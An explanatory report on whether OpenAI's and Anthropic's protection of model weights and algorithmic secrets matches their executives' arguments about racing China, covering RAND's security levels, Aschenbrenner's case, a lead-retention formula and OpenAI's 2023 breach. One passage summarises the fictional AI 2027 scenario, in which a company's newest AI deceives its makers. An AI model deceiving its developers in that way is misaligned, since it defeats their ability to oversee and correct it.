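# AI executives' China-race arguments and the security of their model weights

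## Model weights and how well they can be protected

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts with random weights. A training program runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights until the model predicts the text well. The finished weights are stored in a set of files, and anyone with those files, suitable chips and the right software can run the model.

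Two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, hold some of the most valuable model weights. OpenAI, whose chief executive is Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's chief rival. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2024 and 2025 both men argued publicly that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China in AI. Since a lead in models is largely a lead in weights, by their argument the security of those weights matters well beyond the companies' own profits.

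### Why a copy is as good as the original

Model weights are stored as files, so a stolen copy works as well as the original. The owner may not notice the theft, because the original is still there.

Stealing a model's weights spares the thief the cost of training the model, which is far higher than the cost of running it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by RAND, a research organisation with a long history of work on US national security, compares the two. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Someone who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the plan for how the weights fit together, and computing power to run the model. A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. RAND put the cost of computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of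 a word, and three words make about four tokens). At that price, a model could write the length of a 100,000-word novel for under 70 cents. These are 2024 figures for 2024 models, but the argument depends on the size of the gap between training and running costs, not on the exact amounts.

Someone who steals the weights also escapes all the company's controls on how the model is used. OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep the weights on servers they control, and customers use the models over the internet. The company can train the model to refuse some requests, watch for misuse and cut off a customer. It can also restrict who gets access. AsiaOne reported that in June 2026 OpenAI limited the release of a new model at the Trump administration's request, and Anthropic won the administration's approval for a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model. A thief who has the weights can also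 retrain the model for purposes its maker would have refused.

An owner cannot take back leaked weights. By 2024 RAND had counted at least one leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its day. The news reports it cited were about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

Defenders have one natural advantage in the size of the weights. A leading model's weights run to terabytes, so moving them out of a data centre takes time and creates traffic that a security team can watch for or physically limit. But a commercial model has to be available online around the clock, so its weights can't simply be kept offline.

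### Algorithmic secrets and distillation

AI developers also have algorithmic secrets worth stealing. These are unpublished methods for training and running models, such as a better network design, a way of cleaning training data, or a trick that makes a finished model cheaper to run. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's earlier work to these methods in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* and found them harder to guard than weights. A security team can confine weights to a few servers, but methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and some of the most valuable are short enough to pass on in a conversation.

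The two kinds of theft also have different benefits. Stolen weights can be used the same day, but they are only one model, and newer models will overtake it. A stolen method is of no use until somebody trains a model with it, which takes chips, data and skilled engineers, but it can improve every model they build afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, two years of progress would cut the requirement to an eighth, so a developer who was two years behind in methods and stole the newer ones could in principle do the same work with an eighth of the chips.

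The two thefts overlap somewhat, because a thief who studies stolen weights can work out some of the methods behind them.

Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher", so that the student picks up some of the teacher's abilities. Developers routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. A rival can attempt the same thing without a break-in, using answers collected through an ordinary customer account, whether or not the terms of service allow it. The resulting model imitates the original but has different weights, and it may be weak in areas the collected answers barely covered. A Chinese model may therefore resemble an American one because of distillation, and the resemblance alone doesn't prove that anyone stole the weights.

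### RAND's five attackers and five levels

Most public discussion of how well AI companies protect their weights uses a scale from a May 2024 RAND report. Five RAND researchers, led by Sella Nevo, wrote the report with Dan Lahav of the security firm Pattern Labs. They interviewed 32 experts, including six government information security specialists and fourteen senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of whom worked in security.

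RAND first sorted attackers into five classes by skill, money, time and existing access. The researchers then listed 38 methods of attack, including hacking, physical intrusion and attacks through suppliers or staff, and asked the experts to rate how likely each class was to succeed with each method, on a scale from 1 to 5. Finally, they sorted protective measures into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker. They put a measure against a given attack into the lowest level whose class of attacker scored above 1 for that attack. Each level also includes everything in the levels below it.

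| Level | Attackers it should stop | Upper size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; an insider has much less money but real access |
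| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state attackers | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million, plus state infrastructure and legal cover |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion |

The last two rows matter most for a contest with China. SL4 corresponds to a leading state's routine work, operations of a kind that RAND thought the top cyber powers could each carry out more than 100 times a year. SL5 corresponds to the handful of operations such a state cares about most. RAND defines an insider as someone with legitimate access, such as a disgruntled employee. SL3 should stop an insider who acts alone, but an employee recruited by a foreign intelligence service has that service's resources and so belongs with the state attackers.

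RAND words its security levels cautiously. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its class of attacker, while a system at SL5 need only plausibly be claimed to do so. RAND's feasibility scores cover a single operation, so repeated attempts raise the odds of a theft. Suppose, for illustration, that a company stops 95 percent of routine state operations and that each attempt is independent. The probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds would then be 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent.

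### What levels 3, 4 and 5 ask for

SL3 resembles very good corporate security. The company keeps the weights in a few central places, reduces the number of people who can reach them, and requires those people to use software that lets them use the model without copying the weights. It runs a programme to detect insiders, hires elite outside teams to test its defences, and maintains two independent layers of protection so that one failure does not expose the weights.

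At SL4, the company relies on hardware instead of ordinary software for protection at critical points. Physical limits restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Confidential computing protects the weights in use by shielding them from the rest of the machine while a chip processes them. The number of independent layers of protection rises from two to four. RAND warned that SL4 requires significantly greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than lower levels.

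SL5 resembles the handling of top-secret intelligence. Except for copies serving customers, the weights stay on a network isolated from the outside world, behind eight independent layers of security, and the company accepts some downtime for the sake of security. In 2024 RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible." Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and the researchers thought companies would probably need help from the national security agencies.

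*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is an early attempt to close that gap. It is a preliminary draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that brings together security staff from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. The task force wants leading developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on whatever takes years to arrange, such as secure buildings and chips with built-in protections. Thiergart and colleagues found that current commercial AI chips fall short, and they left open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government powers. They thank OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, which shows that senior security staff at both companies know what the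 highest security level involves, though it does not commit either company to the draft.

The scale is organised expert opinion. RAND reported wide agreement on SL1 and SL2 and some argument over the details of SL3. Experts disagreed fundamentally about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND leaned towards pessimism, partly because states' best operations seldom become public, so a count of known attacks will understate the danger. The levels are also benchmarks without formal certification. Placing a company "at SL3" is a judgement about how its defences compare with a list, and two competent reviewers could differ.

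### Safety policies, chip controls and the question they leave

Each company has a written policy that ties its precautions to what its models can do. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023 and in version 3.0 since February 2026, covers catastrophic risks and sets the company's security aims. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and it likewise requires stronger security as models become more dangerous. RAND observed in 2024 that such policies had not yet spelled out concrete security measures, and it offered the five levels partly to supply them.

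The US government's main tool for preserving the American lead is export controls, which legally limit sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department has required licences for such sales since October 2022, and has revised the limits several times, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening them. The controls are meant to make computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, who need it to train and run models. Export controls suit physical goods, which have to be manufactured and shipped, although smugglers get some chips through. They do little to stop a theft of weights. A Chinese developer with stolen weights would skip the training run and need chips only to use the model, while one with stolen algorithmic secrets would need fewer chips to train its own. How much a chip shortage would still hold back either developer is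 disputed.

So the value of the chip controls depends in part on security inside a few private companies. According to Mehta, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, the *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 that assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3, short of the levels that correspond to state attackers. RAND's scale can't settle whether that is enough, because RAND explicitly said that its levels describe what a set of protections will probably stop and don't prescribe how much protection a company should have. Altman and Amodei have supplied a standard through their arguments about China. If leadership in AI matters as much to the balance of power as they have said, a rival state has every reason to make stealing a leading model one of its top priorities, which is the case SL5 describes. Do OpenAI and Anthropic protect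 their models as well as those arguments would require?

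## The argument that a lead is worth little if the weights can be stolen

The best-known argument that AI companies' security falls short of their claims about the stakes comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who shares the executives' view of those stakes. In June 2024, a few months after OpenAI dismissed him, he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work of a skilled person. He thought AGI was a real possibility by 2027, and that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would follow and decide military competition between states. He wanted the United States to get there first. In the essay on security, "Lock Down the Labs", he complained that American AI companies describe the stakes in much the same way but protect their work about as well as an ordinary software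 start-up does.

### The premises

Aschenbrenner wrote a polemic and did not number his steps. In order, they are roughly these:

1. Leadership in advanced AI will largely decide the balance of power between the United States and China.
2. The American lead consists mostly of information, in the form of model weights and algorithmic secrets.
3. China will try to steal that information, and will try harder as it comes to understand what the information is worth.
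4. The companies' defences would not stop a serious attempt by a state.
5. A thief who gets the information gains most of what the victim spent years and fortunes building.
6. Defences that would stop a state take years to build.

Conclusion: unless the companies start improving their security now, much of the American lead will pass to China just when it matters most.

The argument is especially hard for Altman and Amodei to reject because they assert its first premise themselves. Someone who regards AI as just another useful technology can accept the other five premises without much alarm.

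The second premise is only partly true. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), divided the contest into computing power, models and applications. He put the American advantage in computing power at about tenfold, worth one to two years of progress. Stealing weights would not remove that advantage, because data centres cannot be copied over a network. Alexander still counted the protection of weights as a key factor in a lead in models. On his accounting, a good deal would still matter after a theft, contrary to Aschenbrenner's claim that if China can steal the weights or the key secrets, "none of that matters", including the trillions of dollars of investment.

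It is also unclear whether China will try hard enough to steal the weights. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told a congressional commission in April 2026 that the two countries are running different races. American companies want the most capable system at any cost, while China wants the widest reach for cheap models that are good enough. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), Lohn concluded that this had limited China's motives for stealing AI until recently. He thought those motives were growing, and gave Anthropic's Mythos model as an example. Mythos is very good at finding security flaws, and Anthropic had not made it generally available, so China would have to steal it to learn what it can do. Aschenbrenner had similarly called it a "saving grace" in 2024 that the Chinese leadership probably did not yet take AGI seriously,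 so the companies only had to stay ahead of China's growing effort.

Aschenbrenner had little hard evidence in 2024 for the fourth premise, that the defences would fail. He described researchers discussing their work at San Francisco parties and thousands of employees with access to the most important secrets. He pointed out that Google DeepMind, perhaps the best protected of the leading developers, had rated itself at the bottom of its own five-step security scale. He also cited a criminal case in which a Google engineer allegedly pasted the company's code into a note-taking application, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them without Google noticing at the time.

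His most quotable source was the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had written in March 2024 that American AI labs were "the security equivalent of swiss cheese" and that he assumed China was downloading their research every night. Andreessen began the post, as quoted by Fortune (2024), by asking readers to assume, for discussion, that AI in 2024 was like atomic technology in 1943. He argued that the labs should then have armed guards, and that because they had no such security, the government should nationalise OpenAI at once. Andreessen did not want nationalisation, and according to Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, he was mostly mocking OpenAI's turn towards secrecy.

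Andreessen and Aschenbrenner thus saw the same mismatch between what the labs said and how they guarded their work. Andreessen took it as a reason to doubt the talk, and Aschenbrenner as a reason to fix the security, and the mismatch is consistent with either conclusion. Andreessen himself called his claim about Chinese penetration an assumption, yet the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold was still applying the Swiss cheese phrase to the labs in August 2025. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) also drew on newer material, an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI. The report described attacks costing under $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre, and a way to reconstruct the architecture of a small model from the power its hardware draws.

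### What a thief would gain, and who has to prevent it

Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4's weights would have done China little good, but that weights would become critical once a model could do AI research by itself, because a thief could then set thousands of copies to work on its successor. He said this was the scenario that kept him up at night. He thought algorithmic secrets already mattered, because the companies were working out the methods they would use to train AGI. He reckoned those secrets could be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times more computing power, whereas export controls perhaps tripled Chinese developers' computing costs. He predicted that the companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

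That window closed in June 2026, and the public evidence does not show whether Aschenbrenner was right. He had expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, but Lohn put the usual gap at about half a year. Leaked secrets could explain a gap that small, but so could Chinese researchers being better than Aschenbrenner supposed or having learned a great deal through distillation.

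Covino and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, revised the argument in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised many Americans with the quality of its models. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, their article for the national security website The Cipher Brief, focused more on the models a company keeps for itself than on those its customers use. These internal models include future products still in testing and specialised systems that speed up the company's own research. Covino and Delaney argued that China could use such models in military and cyber operations and to build its own next generation of models. It could also distill a stolen model into smaller ones and so avoid some of the effect of the chip controls. Internal models are attractive to thieves because no customer can buy them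 and the US government may not know they exist.

All these writers agree that companies cannot stop a determined state on their own. Aschenbrenner reported one security expert's estimate that China would probably succeed in stealing AGI weights if that were its top priority, even if private companies did everything they could to prevent it. The expert thought only something close to a government project would bring the chance below 10 percent. Covino and Delaney wanted intelligence agencies to warn companies about attacks and a single federal agency to take charge of supporting those companies.

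Arnold went further and proposed leaving low-risk models alone while putting the most dangerous ones under near-military rules, with cleared staff and data centres that the government audits. He was writing against the Trump administration's light-touch AI Action Plan and against Amodei's proposal to require AI companies by law to be transparent about safety, and he replied that transparency does not stop spies. The industry wants energy, financing and relief from regulation, and Lohn said Congress should first demand assurances that developers can protect what the public is helping them build.

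Someone can accept the argument's claims about security without supporting the race. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who reconstructed Aschenbrenner's case claim by claim in *The Leopold Model* (2024), agreed with him most about security and thought that point held even if the rest of the argument failed. But he opposed speeding up American AI development, and would reconsider only if security improved and other things changed too.

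### Three charges against the executives

Critics who compare the executives' speeches with their companies' security tend to make three accusations at once, each of which needs different evidence: that the executives contradict themselves, that they want a lead but neglect what it takes to keep one, and that they do not believe what they say about China.

"The United States must stay ahead of China" and "a Chinese intelligence service could probably steal our weights" do not contradict each other, and a worried person might well say both. Arnold noted that Amodei has publicly described Chinese industrial espionage as a primary concern for the leading labs, which is close to saying both. To show that an executive contradicted himself, a critic would have to find him claiming that his company's security matched the stakes when he had also said, or signed, something incompatible with that.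 An executive can also consistently claim that AI will be decisive in 2027 while lightly protecting a 2024 model that nobody thinks is decisive, unless he accepts that strong security takes years to prepare.

To show neglect, the critic has to show that the executive wanted the lead to last, that this required better security, that the company could have achieved it, and that the company chose something else. Relevant evidence includes records of what protections existed at a given date, budgets, missed deadlines, and whether the company asked the government for help. Whether the company could have achieved better security depends on whether that means ordinary security or security that can withstand a state. Aschenbrenner thought the companies could quickly have reached the standard of a secretive trading firm, and blamed them for not doing so. He did not think they could have held off an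 all-out Chinese operation alone. It would be unfair to blame an executive for failing at that, but reasonable to ask whether the executive had told the government, plainly and early, that the company needed help.

Aschenbrenner also explained how companies can neglect security without bad faith, which he called a tragedy of the commons. If one company accepts security measures that slow its research by 10 percent, it alone falls behind its American rivals, while the whole country shares the benefit. Every company might prefer that all of them were secure, and still not move first. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to Alexander, defends the companies by arguing that weights are worth billions and that their owners already spend heavily to protect them. Companies do have a commercial incentive to protect their weights, but only in proportion to what they would lose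 themselves, and premise 1 implies that the country would lose far more.

Insincerity is the hardest of the three to prove because it requires evidence of what a person believes, and weak security is poor evidence of that. Aschenbrenner himself observed that state hackers regularly get into Microsoft and had recently stolen its executives' emails, but no one concludes from this that the executives didn't mind. An executive who sincerely feared China might still run a poorly protected company because he was under pressure from competitors, meant to tighten security later, doubted that stolen weights would help China much, or had been told by his security staff that things were better than they were.

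Weak security can be only slight evidence that an executive is insincere. To use invented numbers, suppose a sincere executive's company would have weak security 80 percent of the time, and an insincere executive's company 95 percent of the time. Someone who began at even odds and then learned that the security was weak should raise the probability of insincerity from 50 percent to about 54 percent.

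The odds would move further if private messages or sworn testimony showed an executive dismissing the danger, or if an executive raised China only when a regulation was pending or refused to adopt protections that cost almost nothing. Alexander accused industry leaders in general of stressing the race with China when it helps them avoid regulation, then selling China their best technology when it suits their profits. His evidence was mostly about chips. He cited Nvidia's lobbying to sell advanced processors to China, and David Sacks, the White House "AI and crypto czar", who opposed AI safety regulation while working to loosen chip controls. This is a better kind of evidence than weak security, because selling to a rival is a deliberate act, but it is not evidence about Altman or Amodei, whose companies do not sell chips.

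Aschenbrenner called the companies' attitude "mental dissonance". He wrote that when he raised security, people at the labs agreed that they would all end up in a bunker, and smirked. The smirk may have meant that they didn't believe it, but it could at least as easily have meant that they accepted the prediction and had not changed how they worked.

### What the lead is for

The damage a theft does depends on why the owner wanted the lead. The simplest reason is to have stronger models than China, for military power, economic power or prestige. Theft alone cannot put such an owner behind, because the thief takes only a copy. The worst direct result is a tie in models, and other advantages then decide who is ahead. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this point in *DeepSeek’s success isn’t much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*. He expected China to steal the important early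 models if AI advanced quickly, leaving the two sides roughly equal except in computing power and in how well they used their systems. He thought America would do the same if China were ahead, so he did not attribute the situation only to American carelessness.

A tie may still be bad for the side that was ahead. Aschenbrenner feared that parity in models could be enough for China to win, because it might build power stations and data centres faster and be less cautious in using what it had. But China would need an advantage in such other factors to win from a tie. Greenblatt and Alexander both thought computing power was the most important of these, and Alexander thought the United States was far ahead in it.

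Some people want a lead mainly so that they can give up part of it to work on safety. A developer a year ahead could stop for six months to test a worrying model and still be in front. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to two years would give a reasonable margin to get safety right, while a lead of one or two months would mean a breakneck race with no margin. In 2026 Anthropic argued for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which it said would make safety talks with China possible, among other benefits.

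Theft can ruin this purpose even when the United States stays ahead. AI 2027, a fictional scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, illustrates this. In the scenario, China steals the leading American company's best model in early 2027. Later that year, the company finds signs that its newest AI is deceiving its makers and has to decide whether to go back to a weaker one. China is only a few months behind, and in one of the two endings the company continues with the newer AI and everyone dies. The story is not evidence that this will happen, but it shows why losing months of lead matters. A company that suspects a theft but cannot confirm it may also be afraid to slow down because, as Mowshowitz noted, a developer has to be confident that it has a margin before it will use it.

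The remaining purpose is to keep particular abilities, such as help with biological weapons or with attacks on power grids, away from China and anyone else who might misuse them. A nine-month lead does little to serve this purpose once an adversary has the ability. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accordingly treated weight security as a matter of non-proliferation, as with nuclear material, and discussed it separately from great-power rivalry. Aschenbrenner made the same comparison. Governments try hard to keep nuclear weapons from rogue states even though the established powers would stay far ahead of them, and he listed Russia, Iran and North Korea among the likely thieves of weights.

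A single successful theft defeats this purpose for the stolen model. But even perfect security would not achieve it for long against China, which trains strong models of its own. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that GLM-5.2, a new Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, matched models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks on its own. Protecting American weights delays China's access to a dangerous ability by roughly the length of the lead. That may be long enough to repair the software that a hacking model would attack, but probably not for much else.

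### How much of a lead survives

A simple formula makes it easier to see how much theft could cost. It is an illustration, not a forecast:

retained lead = L × (1 − p × u)

L is the lead in months if nobody steals anything, p is the chance that a theft succeeds at a time when it matters, and u is the share of the lead that a successful theft erases. The value of u ranges from 0, where the stolen files are useless to the thief, to 1, where he catches up completely. Its size is disputed because a thief also needs chips, skilled staff and time.

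Nine months is a reasonable if slightly generous figure for L. Axios reported that Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months in June 2026, and a year earlier Covino and Delaney had cited estimates of seven to ten months. Suppose that the chance of theft is one half and that a theft would eliminate 60 percent of the lead. The lead retained on average is then 9 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) = 9 × 0.7 = 6.3 months. With the same chance of theft and the same percentage loss, a country that wanted to keep 12 months on average would have to build a lead of about 17 months.

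The table gives the retained lead, in months, for other values of p and u when L is nine.

| Chance of theft | Theft hands over 30% of the lead | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.7 | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| 50% | 7.7 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 6.6 | 4.1 | 1.7 |

The lead comes close to worthless only in the bottom right-hand corner. For a country to lose more than nine-tenths of its lead, p × u has to exceed 0.9, and since neither number can be greater than 1, both have to exceed 0.9. That means theft must be nearly certain and must transfer nearly everything. Aschenbrenner assumed both when he compared keeping 90 percent of the American edge, by moving somewhat more slowly, with keeping none of it. A critic who calls the lead worthless has to defend both numbers. It is much easier to support the claim that the lead is worth a good deal less than it appears, since even p = 0.5 and u = 0.6 would reduce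 it by 30 percent.

In that example, the United States has a lead of nine months if the theft fails and 3.6 months if it succeeds; 6.3 months is only the average. Either lead is acceptable to someone who simply wants better models than China has. But a developer who needs six clear months for safety work gets them only if the theft fails, so its chance of having enough time is one half, even though the average is longer than that. If the aim is to keep a dangerous ability out of China's hands, and the stolen model can be used as it stands, success depends almost entirely on p and hardly at all on u.

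By the same arithmetic, when a developer whose weights can be stolen speeds up, its rival's expected date moves forward too. Suppose China would reach some level of ability in 24 months without theft, and the United States in 15. With p and u as before, the expected theft brings China's date forward by 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 months, to month 21.3. If the American companies speed up and get there in month 12, China's expected date moves to month 20.4, because there is a larger lead to steal. The American companies arrive three months sooner, but their lead grows by only 2.1 months because China's date moves forward by 0.9. In general, each month the leader gains brings the rival's expected date forward by p × u months. An executive can therefore be right that speed extends the lead and still be bringing forward the day when China has the technology. If p and u were both 1, China's date would move forward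 as much as the American one, and speed would add nothing to the lead.

The formula wrongly treats L, p and u as independent. A longer lead makes theft more tempting, as Lohn's example of Mythos suggests, so p may rise with L. Lowering p also slows research, which may reduce L. The formula also leaves out the possibility that China, after a theft, passes the United States by building more data centres.

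Better security might also make both sides race harder. The essay *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* points out that if the loser can steal the winner's model, it matters less who wins, so securing the weights gives both sides more reason to hurry. In *Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse*, Jordan considered two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain an advantage by training one, and few would pay to do it. If theft were impossible, whoever reached AGI first could dominate everyone else. Neither writer concluded that weak security is good, and the first extreme is far from the current situation. American companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI even as critics said their models were easy to steal, because customers pay for a model whether or not China has a copy. But an executive who thought p and u were both close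 to 1 would have trouble explaining why it made sense to race China.

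## Sam Altman's case for a democratic lead and OpenAI's security

Sam Altman argued for an American lead in AI in a *Washington Post* opinion article of 25 July 2024, *Who Will Control the Future of AI?* It appeared seven weeks after Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and three weeks after *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal discussions. Altman wanted four things from American government and industry, the first of which was better protection against theft.

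### The choice and the four demands

Altman wrote that there was "no third option": either the United States and its allies would develop AI, spread its benefits and open up access to it, or authoritarian governments or movements would use it to entrench and extend their power. America was ahead, but he thought its leadership "far from guaranteed", because authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to overtake it. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat ‘authoritarian AI’* (Ma, 2024) reports that Altman cited Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race will rule the world, and China's plan to lead in AI by 2030. Altman warned that if such governments took the lead, they would make foreign companies hand over user data and might build new kinds of cyberweapon.

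Axios, which interviewed Altman the day before publication, quoted his four demands at length:

1. Security. AI companies should develop cyberdefences and data-centre protections "to prevent hackers from stealing key intellectual property such as model weights" and training data. The government and the private sector could work on this together, as quickly as possible.
2. Infrastructure. The country needs far more data centres and power plants.
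3. Commercial diplomacy. The government should make clear how it will apply export controls and foreign investment rules, including which chips, training data and code may sit in data centres abroad.
4. Global norms. Altman suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, or like ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's addresses.

In the first demand, Altman presented security as a way for the American-led coalition to keep its lead. He was therefore assuming that the coalition could lose that lead through theft, which conceded his critics' central point. He did not say how likely a theft was, or whether OpenAI could stop a state from carrying one out.

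Altman's choice between a democratic and an authoritarian future also makes model theft look worse than it does on most other views. If every gain for authoritarian governments brings the authoritarian future closer, a stolen model does so directly. But the choice is too stark, because a theft could leave the two sides roughly level, which is neither of his futures. His fourth demand also depends on rival states being able to agree on some rules, and he wrote that this would mean keeping up a dialogue with China.

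In the article, Altman argues for speed less than his talk of a contest suggests. He mostly asked for construction, public support and clear trade rules, and did not ask anyone to train models faster or drop safety precautions. More data centres would still let OpenAI train stronger models sooner. He also wanted the government to act with more urgency. He told Axios that he was not seeing "the level of seriousness that this warrants" in Washington, and that state governments had to do more about power, water and manufacturing.

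This made the article easy to read as lobbying. In GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, Scott Bade of the consultancy Eurasia Group said that Altman wanted to make AI a "national champion", an industry the state subsidises because national power depends on it. In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*, Jason Green-Lowe, who ran an advocacy group for AI safety laws, agreed with Altman about cybersecurity and export controls, but objected that he wanted investments that would benefit his business but no immediate regulation. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell found it ironic that Altman feared the theft of training data that companies like OpenAI had taken from the people who created it.

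The charge that Altman is acting out of self-interest fits his call for infrastructure much better than his call for security. Security costs an AI company money and slows its researchers. A chief executive who cared only about growth would have little reason to ask for more of it unless someone else paid for it, and Altman's wording left open who would pay.

### The intrusion of 2023

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems, according to a *New York Times* report that relied on two people familiar with the incident and is summarised in *OpenAI's internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports* (Dey and Timsina, 2024). The hacker took details about the design of OpenAI's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models.

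OpenAI's executives told the staff about the hack at a meeting in April 2023, and also told the board. They decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI or any other federal law enforcement agency. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they did not consider the incident a threat to national security.

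According to *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024), the breach led Aschenbrenner, then an employee, to write to the board that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024. The company told the *Times* that the memo played no part in the dismissal, and The Information, a technology news site, had reported that he was dismissed over an alleged leak to journalists. An OpenAI spokeswoman also told the *Times* that the company disagreed with his description of its security, and that it had dealt with the breach and informed the board before he joined.

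The hacker took algorithmic secrets and no weights, so the intrusion shows how exposed OpenAI's methods were but proves little about how well the company protected its models. If the executives were right about the hacker, someone near the bottom of RAND's scale, far below a state's intelligence service, got into a place where staff discussed their newest work. But this happened more than a year before Altman's article, and OpenAI had time to improve its security.

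The decision not to call the FBI is harder to defend. OpenAI decided on its own that no foreign government was behind the intrusion, although intelligence agencies know far more than a private company about which seemingly independent hackers work for a state. Fifteen months after the staff meeting, Altman asked in print for a partnership with the government on this kind of security. He may have changed his mind, but in 2023 OpenAI did not use the help that was already available.

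### What OpenAI disclosed in 2024

OpenAI published two accounts of its security shortly before Altman's article. The first, *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), came out on 3 May and was mostly a plan. The company called AI the most sought-after technology of the time and said sophisticated attackers with strategic aims were pursuing it. It explained that a company has to decrypt a model's weights and load them onto machines before anyone can use the model, so whoever controls those machines can steal the weights.

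The plan had six parts. The most ambitious was to build protection into AI chips, so that weights would stay encrypted until they reached a chip and only authorised chips could decrypt them. OpenAI also wanted systems that could run while cut off from the internet, and data centres with round-the-clock monitoring, two-person rules for sensitive work, and perhaps remote "kill switches" to isolate a site or wipe its data. The remaining parts were security audits designed for AI, using AI for cyber defence, and continued research into ways around these measures.

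OpenAI acknowledged that much of this did not exist yet. It said that the measures would take research and investment, and that the new chip protections were immature, with success "far from given". Later that month, a RAND report listed this kind of protection among the requirements for SL4, the level meant to stop a leading state's routine operations. It is very unlikely that OpenAI was protecting its main models this way in mid-2024.

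A month later OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) described controls that the company said it already had on its research supercomputers. Employees needed approval from more than one person to access storage holding sensitive weights, and the permission expired after a set time. The network blocked outgoing traffic except to destinations on an approved list. An internal team and an outside security consultancy tested the defences by attacking them. OpenAI reasonably withheld the details of how it detects intruders.

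These controls would have hindered a lone insider or a hacker with one stolen password, but their value against a state is much less clear. OpenAI did not say which attackers it expected them to stop. It wrote that its protections for weights "may include" the listed measures, and it allowed exceptions when research required them. The description covered the research systems but not the copies of the models that serve ChatGPT's users.

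OpenAI had also built those research systems on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and used a Microsoft product to check who was logging in. Its defences against a state therefore depended partly on Microsoft's, and Aschenbrenner pointed out that state hackers had recently broken into Microsoft. OpenAI recognised this risk in its May plan, which aimed to keep weights out of reach of a cloud provider's engineers and anyone who might recruit them.

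In June OpenAI also appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, to its board and to the board's new safety and security committee. He brought expert knowledge of state cyber operations to the company's oversight, but his appointment did not by itself protect its files.

When Altman wrote his article, OpenAI had a respectable set of conventional controls and a plan for stronger ones. His article was consistent with what the company had published, and his first demand closely resembled its plan, which also called for industry and government to develop new defences together. OpenAI's disclosures do not show whether it could have kept its weights from a capable criminal gang, and they give no reason to think it could have kept them from China. Altman could have said so in the *Post*. His readers learned that American industry had work to do on security,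 but they would have had to find a technical post on OpenAI's website to learn that the company considered existing methods insufficient.

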